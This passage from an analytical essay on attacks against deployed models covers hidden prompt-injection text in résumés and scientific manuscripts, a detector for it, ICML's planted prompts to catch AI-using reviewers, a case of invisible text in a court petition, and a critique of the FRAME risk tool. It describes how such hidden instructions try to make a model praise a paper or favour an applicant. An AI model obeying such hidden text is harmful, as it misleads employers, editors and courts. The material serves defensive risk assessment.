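These stories are also why poor feedback discouraged applicants less than one might expect. People shared the trick on TikTok and Reddit, where one success can persuade thousands and failures attract little attention. Someone judging a new application should therefore ask both what each user can see and whether users talk to each other.

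An employer can detect hidden text without making the model itself harder to fool. Zhang and colleagues' detector compares the colour and size of the text with the page around it, and uses a language model to check only the suspicious passages. It costs about $0.0001 per résumé. Two general detectors of prompt injection caught 7% and 5% of the résumés with hidden text, because they look for commands. A third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained hidden text. Once hidden text no longer works, applicants have to make their claims in visible text, where the recruiter can question them.

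### Reviewing scientific papers

Journals and conferences ask researchers to review each other's papers, and some reviewers paste a paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes. Authors gain a good deal from a favourable review, because publication helps them win jobs and grants. The same hidden sentence would work on any reviewer who does this. Authors also get better feedback than job applicants because they receive the written reviews, though only after weeks or months.

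Other answers lower the concern. The author's name is on the paper, so being caught could damage a career rather than just one application. Several people usually review each paper and an editor decides, and the trick does nothing if they all read the paper themselves. An author can also exaggerate the results openly instead. A few crude attempts seem likely, mostly where reviewers are overworked and authors know how language models behave.

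*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) describes 18 manuscripts with hidden instructions on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Lin found them in July 2025, after a report by Nikkei Asia. Seven contained the same sentence, which demanded a positive review only. The same searches on four other sites, covering mainly biology, medicine and the social sciences, found none. Lin searched for known phrases in public manuscripts, so the count leaves out manuscripts whose authors used different words or removed the text before posting.

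Some authors said they had only meant to catch reviewers who broke the rules against using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as a request to review a different paper. All 18 manuscripts instead asked for praise. But the repeated wording suggests that some authors copied the text from one another without much thought.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) notes that counting the attempts does not show whether any succeeded. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99. In Lin's own brief test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism. What a reviewer asks the model may therefore matter as much as the hidden prompt.

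The conferences then used hidden text themselves. According to The Transmitter, ICML, a large machine learning conference, put hidden prompts into every paper submitted for 2026 and identified hundreds of reviewers who were using AI against the rules. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by reviewers who had also submitted papers. (Copies of the post disagree on whether there were 398 or 506 such reviewers.) Critics call the method a poor way to fix peer review. The violations it caught show that models were reading some of the papers, so an author's hidden instructions could have reached them.

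The risk and the potential benefit to an author have both changed since then. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) reports that ICLR, another machine learning conference, now treats hidden instructions to a model as research misconduct, which raises the risk. The AAAI conference has begun adding an AI-written review to the human reviews of every paper, so hidden instructions there can reach a model even if no reviewer breaks the rules by using one. However, the AI review gives no score, and people still make the decision. A deployer should answer the seven questions again whenever it changes who or what reads the output.

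### The applications named in 2012

The questions can be tested on predictions from the 2012 Dagstuhl workshop. In its manifesto, Joseph and colleagues gave six examples of applications outside traditional computer security where such problems might arise.

| Application | Answers the questions would have given | Events by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media spam | High concern. Advertisers gain, and one message reaches many people. | Spammers attack constantly, though checks on accounts stop many of them. |
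| Plagiarism detection | High concern. Students gain grades, and a method works on many essays. | Students use paraphrasing software and services that disguise machine-written text. |
| Authorship identification | Low to moderate concern. Few writers need to hide their style, and they seldom see the result. | There is little public sign of attacks on software that names an author. |
| Copyright enforcement | High concern. Uploaders see at once whether a film gets through. | Uploaders crop, mirror or speed up films. Others falsely claim to own songs. |
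| Biometrics | High concern where a face opens an account, low where a guard is watching. | Criminals took $77 million from a Chinese tax office. |
| Sentiment analysis | Moderate concern. Companies can score a report before they publish it. | Companies with many machine readers avoided words on a public list of negative terms. |

Students who cheat still have the same incentive to evade plagiarism detection, but the software they must evade has changed. A student who copied an essay once had to get past software that compares texts, and could try to do so with a program that swapped in synonyms. Language models now produce essays that match no existing text, so schools also use software that estimates whether a machine wrote them. Companies sell rewriting services that promise to get past this software. A company can test its method against public detectors and spread the cost over all its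 customers, the same arrangement that makes attacking a shared spam filter profitable. Sales of these services are evidence of demand, but not evidence that the services work.

The same tools have made authorship identification easier to evade, because a chatbot can rewrite an anonymous letter in a neutral style. The people with a reason to evade it, such as whistleblowers and blackmailers, are few and do not publish their methods, so the absence of known cases is little evidence that evasion doesn't happen. In science, the question used to be which person wrote a paper and is now whether a person wrote it. NeurIPS, another machine learning conference, requires position papers to be substantially human-written and asks authors to attest to this, which they can do falsely without attacking any detector.

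In copyright enforcement, it also matters which route is easier for the attacker. An attacker can alter a film to evade automatic matching or, without evading it, claim to own somebody else's song. Better matching would not prevent the false claim, because the software may recognise the song perfectly and still send the royalties to the wrong person.

Biometrics should be judged separately for each use, because a single judgment would be a misleading average. A thief who fools remote face recognition can open an account from anywhere and try again with another stolen photograph. To fool a phone's face lock, a thief needs the phone, and may prefer to watch the owner type the passcode.

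Five of the six settings have drawn manipulation that resembles the prediction, but this is weaker support than it appears. Anyone who answers the questions now already knows what happened. The list also contains only expected targets, so it cannot show whether the same reasoning would have correctly identified the applications that attackers leave alone. If people eventually manipulate 70% of the models that handle material from the public, someone who picked six of those models at random would expect about four to be manipulated.

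The abstract that lists the six does not mention résumé screening, peer review, music royalties or payments for recorded diagnoses. The abstract gives only examples, so these omissions are not failed predictions, but they show how much a list of successful predictions leaves out. The law firm Mintz (2026) describes another case, in which lawyers put invisible text in a petition to stop a court's AI from challenging it. The court found the text and sanctioned them. The lawyers' names were on the petition and a judge would handle it, so answering the questions would have suggested a low chance of success, but would not have ruled out an attempt.

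A fair test would begin with perhaps 40 applications with no known attacks. Several people would separately answer the questions and list the applications they expect attackers to ignore. After two years, reviewers who had not seen the predictions would inspect random samples of inputs from all 40. The applications on these lists would matter most, because a single well-documented attack on one of them would show which answer was wrong. The hospital bed forecast and the library recommender would be good candidates for the lists.

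### What FRAME measures

Technical tools for testing models mostly measure whether an attack can succeed. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, also try to account for the circumstances in which a company uses the model. The system's owner describes it, chooses a possible attacker, such as a customer or an employee, and answers 33 questions. Eleven cover how severe various harms would be, 18 cover how easily the attacker could act and what protection exists, and four cover the model and its data. A language model rewords the questions to suit the system.

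FRAME then scores each type of attack. It multiplies the answers that affect feasibility, takes the logarithm, and rescales the results so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0. It multiplies this feasibility score by the attack's success rate in published experiments on similar systems. If an attack could work both digitally and through physical objects, FRAME combines the two likelihoods. Finally, it multiplies the result by the harm and by ten. An attack with a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 90% and a harm of 0.8 would score 5.8 out of 10.

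Multiplication correctly gives a score of zero to any attack that needs something the attacker cannot get. But if the rescaling covers one system at a time, as the description suggests, the easiest attack on a very secure system still gets a feasibility of 1. The scores would then be better for ranking attacks on one system than for comparing systems.

The success rates also come from laboratories, and 56% of the papers behind them concern computer vision. A language model extracted the figures, and a manual check of 50 records gave an average accuracy score of 0.8.

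Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including one that scores product reviews and one that detects malware in email. The people who worked on each system answered the questionnaire and later said whether they agreed with the five top-ranked attacks. Three specialists in attacks on machine learning then discussed the results and gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for accuracy. They also suggested asking how many queries an attack needs.

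This suggests that informed people find the rankings sensible, which is useful for a tool aimed at non-specialists. It is weak evidence that the rankings are right, because the judges saw them before giving an opinion, the specialists reached their opinion as a group, and nobody compared the scores with actual attacks.

None of the 33 questions covers what the attacker would gain, whether he could keep it, or whether he has an easier route. The severity questions concern harm to the owner, which can differ greatly from the attacker's gain. A wrong bed forecast could seriously harm a hospital even though no outsider profits. Michael Smith's fake plays earned him about $8 million but cost the streaming services little, so a service that answered honestly might have given the fraud a low score.

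The review-scoring system shows how this omission can mislead. FRAME ranked evasion highest there, as the specialists did, and scored it 5.98 for an attacker who keeps submitting altered reviews and watches where they appear. To estimate the effect of adversarial training, Shapira and colleagues multiplied that score by 30%, the attack's success rate against models trained this way in published experiments, which cut it to 1.80. But sellers on Amazon pay real customers to buy the product and write an ordinary five-star review. Adversarial training does nothing about that, so a platform would be wrong to take the lower score as a forecast of fewer fake reviews.

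A company with 50 models could start with the questions about gain, other checks and easier routes, which need no technical work and might reduce the 50 to five or six that somebody has a reason to mislead. FRAME could then help the engineers decide which attacks on those models to test first, provided they add attacks that never appear in research papers, such as paying a stranger for a review.
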